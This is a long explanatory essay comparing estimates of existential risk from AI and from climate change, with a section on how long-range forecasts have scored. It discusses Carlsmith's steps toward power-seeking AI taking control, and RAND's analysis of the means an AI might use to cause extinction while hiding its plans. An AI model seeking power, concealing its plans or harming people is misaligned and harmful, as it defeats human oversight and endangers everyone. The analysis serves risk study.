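Nobody has data on what 6°C of warming would do to humanity, so anyone estimating the chance that it would kill everyone has to argue for a figure. Estimating the risk from AI requires such arguments at nearly every step. Toby Ord is one of the few people to have worked through both risks and put the results on the same scale. In *The Precipice*, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 10 from AI, more than from all other causes combined, and about 1 in 1,000 from climate change.

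### Ord's two estimates

Ord built the AI figure from two judgements. He thought there was about a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at almost every task within the century, which was roughly what AI researchers expected at the time. If that happened, he gave a 20% chance that humanity would lose control of its future, making the overall risk 10%. He worried because humans dominate other species through their mental abilities, and nobody knew how to ensure that a more capable system would pursue the goals its developers intended. Someone who now considers such AI certain this century but keeps Ord's 20% would double his figure.

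Ord looked for a way climate change could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, but found none convincing. He noted that even at 20°C of warming, many coastal and high-altitude areas would stay cool enough for people to survive. His 1 in 1,000 estimate is largely an allowance for what climate scientists might have missed.

Both figures cover permanent collapse and loss of power as well as extinction, but the ranking probably holds for extinction alone. By Ord's estimates, the chance of extinction from climate change is at most 0.1%, since that figure covers every kind of climate catastrophe. AI would be the greater extinction risk if an AI catastrophe had more than a 1 in 100 chance of killing everyone.

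*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's caveat that his numbers are meant "to show the right order of magnitude" rather than to be precise, and warns that readers may still anchor on them. If each estimate could be wrong by up to a factor of three in either direction, the AI risk would be between about 3% and 30% and the climate risk between 0.03% and 0.3%, so AI would still be at least ten times as likely to cause a catastrophe.

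In a later lecture, *The Precipice revisited* (2024), Ord said that the risk from climate change was falling because countries had made progress on emissions and better knowledge of climate sensitivity had made extreme warming seem less likely. But between its last two rounds of assessment, the IPCC lowered the temperatures at which it expects several kinds of severe harm. A given amount of warming now looks more dangerous, which offsets some of the benefit of expecting less warming.

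### Why extreme warming would probably leave survivors

Two longer studies of climate change give lower figures than Ord's. One is John Halstead's book-length report *Climate Change and Longtermism* (2022), written as background research for a book by William MacAskill. The other is *Climate change*, by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that could reduce global risks.

80,000 Hours and Halstead both estimated an upper limit on how hot the planet could get. The highest estimate 80,000 Hours found for the fossil fuels that people could ever extract was 2,860 billion tonnes of carbon. Burning about that much would raise the CO2 concentration to around 2,000 ppm, more than four times today's level. Halstead estimated that this would most likely cause 7°C of warming, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9.5°C. He found it hard to construct a plausible scenario in which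 people burned that much, because coal mining would have to improve greatly while clean energy stalled.

Feedbacks could add to this warming. The most extreme is a runaway greenhouse effect, in which warming evaporates water and the vapour causes more warming until the oceans are gone, as probably happened on Venus. According to Halstead, models suggest that starting a runaway greenhouse effect on Earth would take at least 3,000 ppm of CO2, more than the available fuel could produce. Warmer seas could also release methane from ice-like deposits under the ocean floor, but the IPCC expects that to take centuries or millennia. Thawing permafrost might add about 1°C in the worst case.

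The most concerning feedback in both studies involves clouds. In one model, the clouds that shade large areas of ocean could break up at around 1,200 or 1,300 ppm, adding 8°C of warming and bringing the total to about 13°C. Many scientists consider the model too simple, but there is no consensus that it is wrong.

80,000 Hours examined whether people could survive 13°C of warming. Outdoor work would be impossible for most of the year in the tropics and for about half the year in regions that are now temperate, but a large part of the Earth's land would remain habitable. If all the polar ice eventually melted, the sea would rise by about 80 metres and flood fifty major cities, though most land would stay above water. Farming would probably fail in India and places with a similar climate, because rice, wheat and maize die above certain temperatures. Some land that is now too cold to farm would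 become usable. Losing every pollinating insect would reduce agricultural production by only about 10%, according to models.

Halstead also pointed out that the planet has several times been 17°C or more warmer than today, and life survived. In the last 145 million years, hot periods and rapid warming have not coincided with ecological disaster. Earlier ones sometimes did, and Halstead had to rely on a theory that the geography and ecosystems of the time were unusually vulnerable. This record is better evidence that life would survive than that billions of people could keep feeding themselves.

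The table compares the resulting estimates. Halstead's direct estimate has no deadline, and his indirect one is for existential catastrophe rather than extinction.

| Estimate | Direct risk from warming | Risk through war, pandemics and other threats |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, 2022 version | About 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 80,000 Hours, current version | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |
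| Halstead | At most about 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 100,000, and hard to get above 1 in 1,000 |

The physical argument against direct extinction from climate change is strong, because the evidence suggests that none of heat, flooding or crop failure would reach everywhere. It is less clear that the probability is below the stated maximum of one in a million. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the argument overlooks something important, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction if it does. This possibility alone adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction, ten times that maximum.

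The indirect estimates have a weaker basis. 80,000 Hours guessed that the indirect risk was at most a few orders of magnitude higher than the direct risk, which gave an estimate of 1 in 10,000. In 2022 it had assumed one order of magnitude. Critics of the 2022 version replied that the size of the direct risk does not limit the size of the indirect one. Warming could have almost no chance of killing everyone by itself and still make a nuclear war much more likely.

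Halstead tried to estimate the indirect risk by modelling its causes. He thought the most likely route was that failing harvests would start civil wars, some of which would then draw in other countries. He could see this contributing to a war between India and Pakistan, or India and China, but found it hard to see warming as an important cause of war between the United States and either Russia or China. He acknowledged that many of the numbers in his model had almost no research behind them.

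### The case that researchers have neglected the worst outcomes

Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, argued that this lack of research was itself a danger. They called for a research programme on how climate change might lead to worldwide collapse or extinction through famine, extreme weather, war and disease acting together. In one scenario, about 2 billion people would live in extremely hot regions by 2070, compared with about 30 million today. Those regions include two nuclear-armed countries and seven laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens. The paper did not estimate the probability of extinction.

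Beard and Kemp later criticised Ord and MacAskill for answering an easier question than the one that matters. Ord asked whether warming would make the Earth uninhabitable, and MacAskill asked whether it would make farming impossible. Neither answer shows what would happen to societies that faced heat, hunger, migration and war at once.

Beard and Kemp give one example that is particularly hard to capture by studying each effect alone. Governments might cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If a nuclear war then stopped the spraying for a long time, the warming that the particles had masked would return quickly. The war's survivors would face a sudden change in climate just when they were least able to cope with it.

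Beard and Kemp also reported that the IPCC mentions warming of 3°C and above less often than its probability would justify. They blamed this partly on the Paris Agreement, which directed research toward 1.5 and 2°C, and partly on scientists' reluctance to seem alarmist after years of attacks from the fossil-fuel industry.

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that researchers should study catastrophic scenarios but denied that such scenarios had been ignored. They pointed out that the IPCC and the wider public debate had given a great deal of attention to an extremely high-emissions scenario. Kemp's team answered in *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022) that catastrophic risks are neglected, plausible and safe to study.

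Both descriptions of the research can be accurate, because many scientists have used the highest emissions scenario to calculate particular effects, such as crop yields or sea level, while few have studied how those effects might combine to make a society fail. Estimates of deaths from very high warming differ widely, which suggests how little anyone knows about it. One expert told 80,000 Hours that a world 13°C warmer would probably lead to hundreds of millions of deaths. Richards and colleagues (2023) estimated about 6 billion deaths from starvation by 2100 with 8–12°C or more, at least six times as many. *I think most climate scientists do not predict human extinction from warming*, an online comment, objects that Richards's team assumed farmers would not move their crops to new land. Even 6 billion deaths would leave about 2 billion people alive.

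The argument about cascades is therefore much stronger for collapse than for extinction. A chain of failures through trade, finance and government would do the least harm to people who grow their own food in remote places, because they depend least on those systems. Warming would probably lead to extinction only if something else, such as an engineered pathogen or a hostile AI, killed the survivors of the collapse.

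Ord's figures give a rough idea of how much climate change's indirect effects might matter. He put the total risk of existential catastrophe at 1 in 6, or 16.7%. If severe warming raised the total by a twentieth, to 17.5%, it would contribute about 0.8 percentage points, eight times his figure for climate change. An increase that large would support Beard and Kemp's complaint that studying only direct effects misses most of the risk. But to match the 10% that Ord gave AI, warming would have to account for 60% of the total. Much of its contribution would also come from making an AI disaster more likely, for example by increasing conflict between countries racing to build powerful systems. Halstead added that AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons have indirect effects too, so a fair comparison would have to include those effects.

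### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known step-by-step estimate for AI comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) considers AI that can plan, understands its situation well enough to see how power would help it, and outperforms the best people at important tasks such as science, engineering and persuasion. Carlsmith asked whether such systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He gave each step a probability, assuming all the earlier ones had happened.

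| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build versions that don't seek power in unintended ways than versions that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that do great damage (more than $1 trillion) | 65% | 13.5% |
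| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The answer is about 5%, but it is very sensitive to the inputs. Adding ten percentage points to every step, with the last one capped at 100%, gives 12.7%, and subtracting ten from every step gives 1.6%. Most people could not say whether their probability for a step was 40% or 50%, but an error of that size in the same direction at every step would multiply the result by about two and a half or cut it to about a third.

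Raising the last step from 95% to 100% would barely change the total, but doubling the third from 40% to 80% would double it. A reader who is certain that companies will build such AI and want to use it can set the first two steps to 100%, which raises the total to 9.9%. By 2022, Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10%. Reviewers who put their own numbers into the argument got totals from far below 1% to more than 70%.

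Multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps can also bias an estimate downward. Few people feel comfortable giving any step more than 90%, and ten steps at 90% multiply to only 35%. Dividing the path to an event into enough steps can therefore make almost any event look improbable. Nate Soares, who runs an AI safety research institute, has argued that the method also misleads because there are many routes to disaster and humanity has to avoid all of them. For example, Carlsmith's calculation leaves out catastrophes in which people deliberately use AI to kill.

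A sequence of steps can also make a risk look larger than it is, because readers who accept each step as reasonable may not notice that the argument relies on a kind of AI that might never behave as described. Writing the steps down is most useful for finding where people disagree. Two people whose estimates are 1% and 20% can find out whether they differ about how hard AI is to control or about whether people would stop a dangerous system in time.

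Carlsmith's 5% is the probability that AI permanently takes power by 2070. Such a takeover might leave people alive, so estimating the risk of extinction requires a seventh step, the probability that the takeover leads to extinction. Setting that at 50% gives a 2.6% risk of extinction by 2070, while setting it at 2% gives 0.1%.

### Whether an AI could kill everyone

Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American policy research organisation, examined that last step in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it by considering three methods an AI might use: nuclear war, engineered diseases, and deliberately changing the climate.

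They judged that there are too few nuclear weapons to kill everyone, even allowing for the cold and famine after a war. They considered an engineered disease more plausible, but even an extremely lethal one would probably miss some isolated groups. An AI would have to find those people and kill them by other means.

The third method is deliberate global warming. Some industrial gases trap thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of CO2 and stay in the air for a very long time. RAND's team thought that an AI with control of enough factories might produce enough of these gases to make the Earth uninhabitable. The case against extinction from ordinary warming depends on the limited supply of fossil fuel, which would not limit the production of these gases.

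In all three scenarios, the AI would need to intend extinction, control important physical systems, keep running without human maintenance, and hide its plans or persuade people to help. Vermeer's team concluded that this would be immensely difficult but couldn't rule it out. They gave no probability, so sceptics can't use the study to show that the risk is below any particular figure.

Emphasizing intention may make extinction look harder than it would be. If people died as a side effect of an AI remaking the environment, as in ÓhÉigeartaigh's scenario, the AI would not need a plan to find every survivor. But an AI that still relied on human workers and power stations would have a strong reason not to kill everyone quickly.

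The main argument against extinction from either AI or climate change is that people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the world. This argument is weaker for AI because a hostile system could follow survivors or change its methods. Warming can't respond to what survivors do, so moving somewhere cooler or finding a new crop permanently solves part of the problem. This difference is the best reason in any of these studies for ranking AI higher on extinction, but it applies only if developers build an AI with such abilities and lose control of it.

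### The warnings of autumn 2026

The argument became much more public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* that Coxon had spent three years training models at Anthropic and OpenAI, and that he accused both companies of racing toward AI that improves itself. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within ten years was a reply to Coxon.

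In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger had called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but said he remained very worried about later ones. He could reach his figure without considering any single step almost certain. For example, a 60% chance of superintelligence within the decade, a 40% chance that developers fail to align it and a 45% chance that this failure kills everyone multiply to 10.8%. These inputs are illustrative, since Hubinger's post did not divide his estimate into steps.

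Jake Gold, a software engineer, argued in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) that the public hears "10%" from the head of alignment science as an expert measurement, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Epidemiologists in the COVID pandemic, by contrast, could study earlier outbreaks. Gold accepted that AI poses serious risks and that engineers can use subjective probabilities to compare their beliefs, but he wanted them to warn the public without giving a figure.

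His objection to the evidence applies equally to confident low estimates, because someone who says the chance is one in a million has no record of AI extinctions either. Gold also complained that Hubinger had less than ten years of professional experience, but much more experienced people disagree just as widely. Axios reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy put p(doom) at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, called that outcome "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, wrote in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) that there was about a 50% chance "we all die" because of AI smarter than humans.

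Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, was also sceptical of exchanging such numbers as a way to begin a serious conversation about AI. He described a new project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast harms of different sizes. The systems put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. These forecasts conflict with Hubinger's despite the different definitions, because killing everyone by 2036 would also mean killing a billion people by 2050. Harford saw an advantage in including smaller disasters, because people can observe whether those happen and may learn something about the larger ones.

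Many people suspected that the warnings were a form of marketing. In mid-September, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president partly to answer that suspicion. Green (2026) explained in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* that mathematicians could see for themselves how fast AI was developing. Terence Tao, who hosted the announcement on his blog, supported the letter but was ineligible to sign because he had worked with AI companies.

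The signatories are independent, so a commercial motive is unlikely. However, the AI progress they had seen was in mathematics. AI becoming very good at mathematics is strong evidence for Carlsmith's first step, that highly capable AI is possible, but much weaker evidence about whether such systems would seek power or whether people could stop them.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who takes the risk from AI seriously, argued in public with the psychologist Steven Pinker, who doubts it. Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) responded to Pinker's reasons for thinking that AI might not be so dangerous. Pinker followed in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which distinguished AI safety from AI doom. He has argued for years that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals and does not imply a wish to dominate anyone.

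The mathematician Timothy Gowers relied on a similar argument in January 2025. He recalls in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that his main objection then was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. The usual reply is that human-like desires are unnecessary. A chess program has no wish to win in the human sense, but it reliably finds moves that defeat its opponent. A system that planned equally well in the real world could harm people who stood in the way of its task, whether or not it felt anything. Gowers now places his earlier arguments in the bottom "layer" of the debate, among the objections that occur to people first and have well-known answers. He says those answers may be wrong, but anyone who dismisses the risk needs a response to them.

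Gowers wrote that until recently his "anxiety of choice was climate change". He began to study AI risk after Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, left mathematical research to work on AI safety and asked him to advise a new institute. Gowers did not say that he now thought climate change less dangerous. He had thought much less about AI and knew that many intelligent people disagreed with him, and he said he was far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position.

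He did use a calculation to explain why a small change in the probability could matter. If mathematicians reduced the chance of extinction from AI by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. By the same method, eliminating a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction from climate change would save the same number. With 80,000 Hours' current guess of 1 in 10,000, the figure would be about 800,000, not counting deaths from warming that didn't cause extinction.

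## How forecasts over decades have turned out

Most forecasts of extinction from AI or climate change look 25 years or more ahead. Researchers have scored many forecasts about elections, wars and prices a year or two ahead, but very few made a decade or more in advance. The results of those few vary widely by subject, so they don't support a general claim that long-range forecasting works or that it is hopeless.

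### Why most old forecasts cannot be scored

*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* describes an attempt by Open Philanthropy to find out how accurate past forecasts over ten years or more had been. The foundation was interested because it makes grants that may take decades to have their effect. It learned very little, mainly because hardly anyone had stated their forecasts in a form that could be scored.

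Many predictions were too vague to judge. One from 1964 was that "reliable" weather forecasts would arrive between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate they had to be. Another from the same year was that a central data store with "wide access" would exist by 1991, which was right if wide access means thousands of people but not if it means billions.

Even precise forecasts rarely came with a probability, which makes it hard to judge calibration. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is perfectly calibrated if they claimed to be 50% sure, but overconfident if they claimed 90%. The difficulty of the old questions is also hard to judge. Anyone can build a good record by predicting that the world will still have more than 5 billion people in ten years, so a fair test should compare forecasters with a simple method, such as assuming that nothing changes. Because few of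 the organisers planned to check the answers, forecasters also had little reason to try hard.

Open Philanthropy then paid for a new study of several hundred old forecasts, but the scoring method created new problems. The researchers treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. In 1978, for example, someone forecast that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would be registered as employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which most people would call a near miss. But the share had already reached 55% in 1985, so the researchers recorded a failure with an error of five years.

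Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, cite an earlier study's often-quoted finding that 38% to 39% of technology forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, but only 14% at eleven years or more. Open Philanthropy's study copied that earlier study's method, so the 14% may also include many near misses. But Kott and Perconti themselves judged 1990s forecasts about military technology in 2020 to be quite accurate overall.

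The psychologist Philip Tetlock had avoided most of these problems in a large study of political experts, published in 2005. Open Philanthropy reanalysed his figures and found that the experts' forecasts accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes over one or two years, and about 13% over longer periods, mostly three to five years. That is a gentler decline than Tetlock described when he later wrote that the experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", a line people often cite as proof that nobody can forecast further ahead. He had also collected some 25-year forecasts, but nobody could score them until 2022.

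### Twenty-five years of nuclear weapons and borders

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports how long-range forecasts scored, and is the closest thing to a direct test of probabilities over decades.

Tetlock questioned 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a region would secede or a border between two countries would move. Four people in 1988 and 11 in 1997 counted as specialists on nuclear weapons, as did nine in 1997 on borders. The rest were highly educated people from other fields.

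Participants made their forecasts under poor conditions, spending about a minute on each country and having to answer in steps of ten percentage points. Tetlock told them to round down to zero if the chance seemed closer to zero than to 10%, and 65% of all answers were zero.

The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. One comparison column shows the score for always forecasting no change. The other shows the score for giving change the same probability on every question, equal to how often change actually occurred, which nobody could have known beforehand.

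| Subject and horizon | Share that changed | Specialists | Generalists | "No change" | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
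| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

Everyone became less accurate as the horizon lengthened, but the nuclear specialists still did well at 25 years. They gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went nuclear and 9% to those that did not, while the generalists gave 52% and 13%. The specialists also raised false alarms less often. When they put the chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists.

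Specialist knowledge made no measurable difference to forecasts of border changes. Over 25 years, specialists gave the changes that happened an average probability of 37%, slightly lower than the generalists' 41%.

#### Why knowledge helped with bombs but not with borders

Tetlock and his co-authors suggest that forecasters have more solid science to draw on when predicting the spread of nuclear weapons than when predicting when a province will break away. Building a nuclear weapon takes years of engineering that outsiders understand well. A forecaster can learn a lot by asking whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its survival is in danger, and whether allies could reassure it or sanctions stop it. One participant in 1997 wrote that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India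 and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006.

This explanation is plausible but untested, and the nuclear result depends on very few events. India, Pakistan and North Korea were the only countries in the study that became nuclear powers. Specialists who had followed those three closely would look like excellent forecasters, but the study can't show whether they would do as well with the next three.

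If the explanation is right, it applies unevenly to the two extinction risks. Calculating temperature from emissions resembles the nuclear questions because it depends on physics that does not change. Predicting whether countries in a hotter world would go to war is much more like the border questions. AI forecasters can use some regular trends, such as the growth of computing power, but they have no established theory of how a system far more capable than people would behave.

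#### What the choice of slow subjects does to the result

Tetlock and colleagues wanted to know whether any long-range forecasting skill exists at all, so they chose slow-changing subjects on which forecasters had a fair chance. A subject qualified if it changed in at least 5% but less than 25% of cases over 25 years. They accept the objection that they were "posing easy questions in a placid period of history", but specialists had no advantage even on many of these questions.

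Human extinction would not have qualified for the study, because it has never happened in recorded history. The closest question was about nuclear war. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave an average chance of 11% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the other participants gave 18%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if someone had.

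That single outcome is very weak evidence about which estimate was right. The 11% estimate implied an 89% chance of peace and the 18% estimate an 82% chance, so peace was only about 1.09 times as likely under the lower estimate. Even if the true risk had been 5% every year, the chance of 25 years without a nuclear attack would have been 28%.

The same arithmetic applies to the 2022 tournament, where the median forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The experts' median implies a 97% chance that humanity avoids this outcome, and the superforecasters' implies 99.62%. The ratio of these probabilities is only 1.03, so survival to 2100 could not by itself show which group was right.

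The nuclear specialists' advantage was no guide beyond 25 years. They put the chance of a nuclear attack within 100 years at 40%, and the other participants put it at 42%.

#### Longer horizons and larger groups

The study also has some evidence on how people adjust a probability for a longer period. If the risk is constant, an event with a 20% chance of happening within five years has a 36% chance within ten years and a 67% chance within 25. Participants raised their estimates for longer periods, but most of those who started at 10% or more raised them too little. Tetlock's team suspects that people stay too close to the first number they give. A forecast for 2100 made straight after one for 2030 could be too low for the same reason.

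In every period, the group's average forecast was more accurate than those of most of its members, and averaging helped most over 25 years. This is a reason to prefer a panel's combined figure to one researcher's, though averaging can't correct a mistake that everyone on the panel shares.

Tetlock's team also fitted curves to the scores and extended them to later dates. On this projection, border forecasters would, soon after the 50-year mark, do no better than if they had answered 50% to every question, while nuclear specialists would still do better than that at 100 years. But answering 50% to every question is very easy to beat when the events are rare. It scores 0.25, which is worse than the 0.12 scored by always forecasting no change on the 25-year nuclear questions.

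### How forecasts of AI turned out

There is no 25-year record for probabilities about modern AI. The longest useful test comes from the 2022 tournament, in which 38 of the 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. Four of the resolved questions were about AI abilities, and both groups had underestimated progress on all four. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

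| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

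A good forecaster will sometimes give 2.3% to an event that happens, but four surprises in the same direction are harder to excuse. If the four events had been unrelated, the chance of all of them happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so it is fairer to say that each group made one large mistake about the speed of progress, and that the superforecasters' mistake was larger.

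People who forecast AI over a single year have done better. The research group Epoch AI reviewed 421 people's predictions of how AI would develop in 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best system scored 40.7%. Their forecasts were almost exactly right for a test of machine-learning research, too high for a programming test (88% against an actual 81%) and too low for a cybersecurity test (62% against 82%).

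They did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected three leading AI companies to have a combined annual revenue rate of $16 billion by the end of the year, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise from "medium" to "high" its rating of how much its models could help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and it did. But they overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to call computers and advancing technology the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

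Assessing the risk of catastrophe requires forecasts of AI's effects, and these were the weaker forecasts. Epoch AI suggests that this is because forecasters had less good data to extrapolate from. Benchmark scores are published every few months, but nobody has a comparable series for the danger from engineered diseases, let alone for loss of control.

#### The Millennium Prize problems

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel considered a much harder mathematical test, the Millennium Prize problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by the time of the survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve another, or substantially help to solve it, by 2040. A quarter of the experts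 gave less than 30%, and another quarter gave more than 81%.

It happened in little more than a year. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of code and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. It adds that OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in September.

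The median forecast, 60% by 2040, was on the right side of 50% and has a respectable Brier score of 0.16. The timing was much more surprising. At a constant yearly chance, that forecast implies only about a 7% chance by the end of November 2026, and an expert's forecast of 30% implies about 3%. Most experts presumably expected the yearly chance to rise as AI improved, which would make these early figures even smaller.

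The question's wording matters here too. On Metaculus, 17 people had forecast when an AI "operating independently" would solve one of the problems and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. Their median forecast in June 2026 was December 2035. The Riemann proof does not clearly meet the "operating independently" condition, because Alpöge guided the search. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

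The panel also expected too little progress on a more practical measure. METR tracks the length of the software tasks, in hours of a human expert's time, that AI systems can complete at least 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened, METR published a result of 3.1 hours, which was more than four-fifths of the expected increase.

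Forecasters have been responding to these surprises. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's eventual importance about twice as much as experts did. If AGI comes this century, superforecasters now expect it in 2047, slightly sooner than the experts, who expect it in 2050. The low figures from 2022 are therefore a poor guide to superforecasters' current views on the speed of AI.

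It is less clear how far the surprises should change anyone's estimate of extinction. In 2022 the superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 rose only to 1% when they assumed AGI by 2070. Someone who held that view and became certain of AGI by 2070 because of the Riemann proof would therefore put the risk at about 1%. They would have reason to go higher only if they had been wrong about what AGI would do as well as when it would arrive, and none of the resolved questions tested that.

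### How climate projections turned out

Climate scientists have published numerical projections of global temperature since about 1970, which gives them a much longer record. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Zeke Hausfather and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. Ten of the projections were consistent with the measurements.

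Several of the others failed because their authors guessed wrong about emissions. To separate these errors from errors about how the climate responds, Hausfather's team compared how much each model warmed for a given amount of extra trapped heat. On that test, 14 of the 17 agreed with the measurements.

The best-known example is James Hansen's 1988 projection. His middle scenario had about 50% more warming than occurred, largely because he expected more methane and more of the industrial gases that damage the ozone layer. Governments had just agreed to phase out many of those gases. With the emissions corrected, his model did quite well. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, also overestimated warming. It projected about 0.3°C per decade (with a range of 0.2 to 0.5°C) if emissions continued as usual, but the actual rate over the next thirty years was about 0.2°C.

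These projections were more impressive than they may now appear, because the world had hardly warmed between the 1940s and 1970. Anyone who extended the recent trend in 1970 would have predicted little change. The early modellers used physics to predict warming before it was clear in temperature records. No AI forecast has yet passed such a test over several decades.

Forecasts related to emissions have also had some success. One of the old forecasts that Open Philanthropy collected, from 1972, was that CO2 would reach 380 ppm by 2000. It reached about 370 ppm, up from about 327 in 1972. By a strict standard the forecast was wrong, but it overestimated the increase by only about a quarter.

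This record supports conditional forecasts of the warming that follows from a given amount of greenhouse gas, but it covers a rise of roughly 1°C. A model could have forecast that warming perfectly and still have missed a threshold far outside modern experience, such as the possible break-up of ocean clouds at 1,200 ppm. No one has a scored record of forecasting how many people die, or which governments fall, at high levels of warming, and the disagreement about climate change and extinction depends on those outcomes.

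It may still be possible to test long-range emissions forecasts made by people rather than models. Tetlock's project collected 25-year forecasts of CO2 emissions per person in 25 countries, according to Open Philanthropy, but the 2024 study did not score them.

#### Clean technology

Participants in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic in their shorter-range forecasts about cutting emissions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. In June 2026, price analysts at S&P Global still put the cost at €8.53 per kilogram in the Netherlands.

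The error was far greater for machines that remove CO2 directly from the air. Superforecasters expected them to capture 320,000 tonnes in 2024 and experts expected 600,000, but the machines captured about 10,000.

Climate Action Tracker's estimate of warming under current policies has fallen by almost 1°C since 2015, even though both of these technologies disappointed. These two cases therefore don't show that people generally expect too much progress on climate change.

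### Whether better forecasters see more danger

The short-range questions in the 2022 tournament have so far not shown whose forecasts for 2100 to trust, although the organisers hoped they would. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of the long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, meaning that the more accurate forecasters were about as worried about extinction as the others.

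Epoch AI found a similar result in the 2025 AI survey, where participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. However, three-quarters of participants gave more than a 10% chance that such AI would lead to an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction, so the survey mostly compared worried people with each other.

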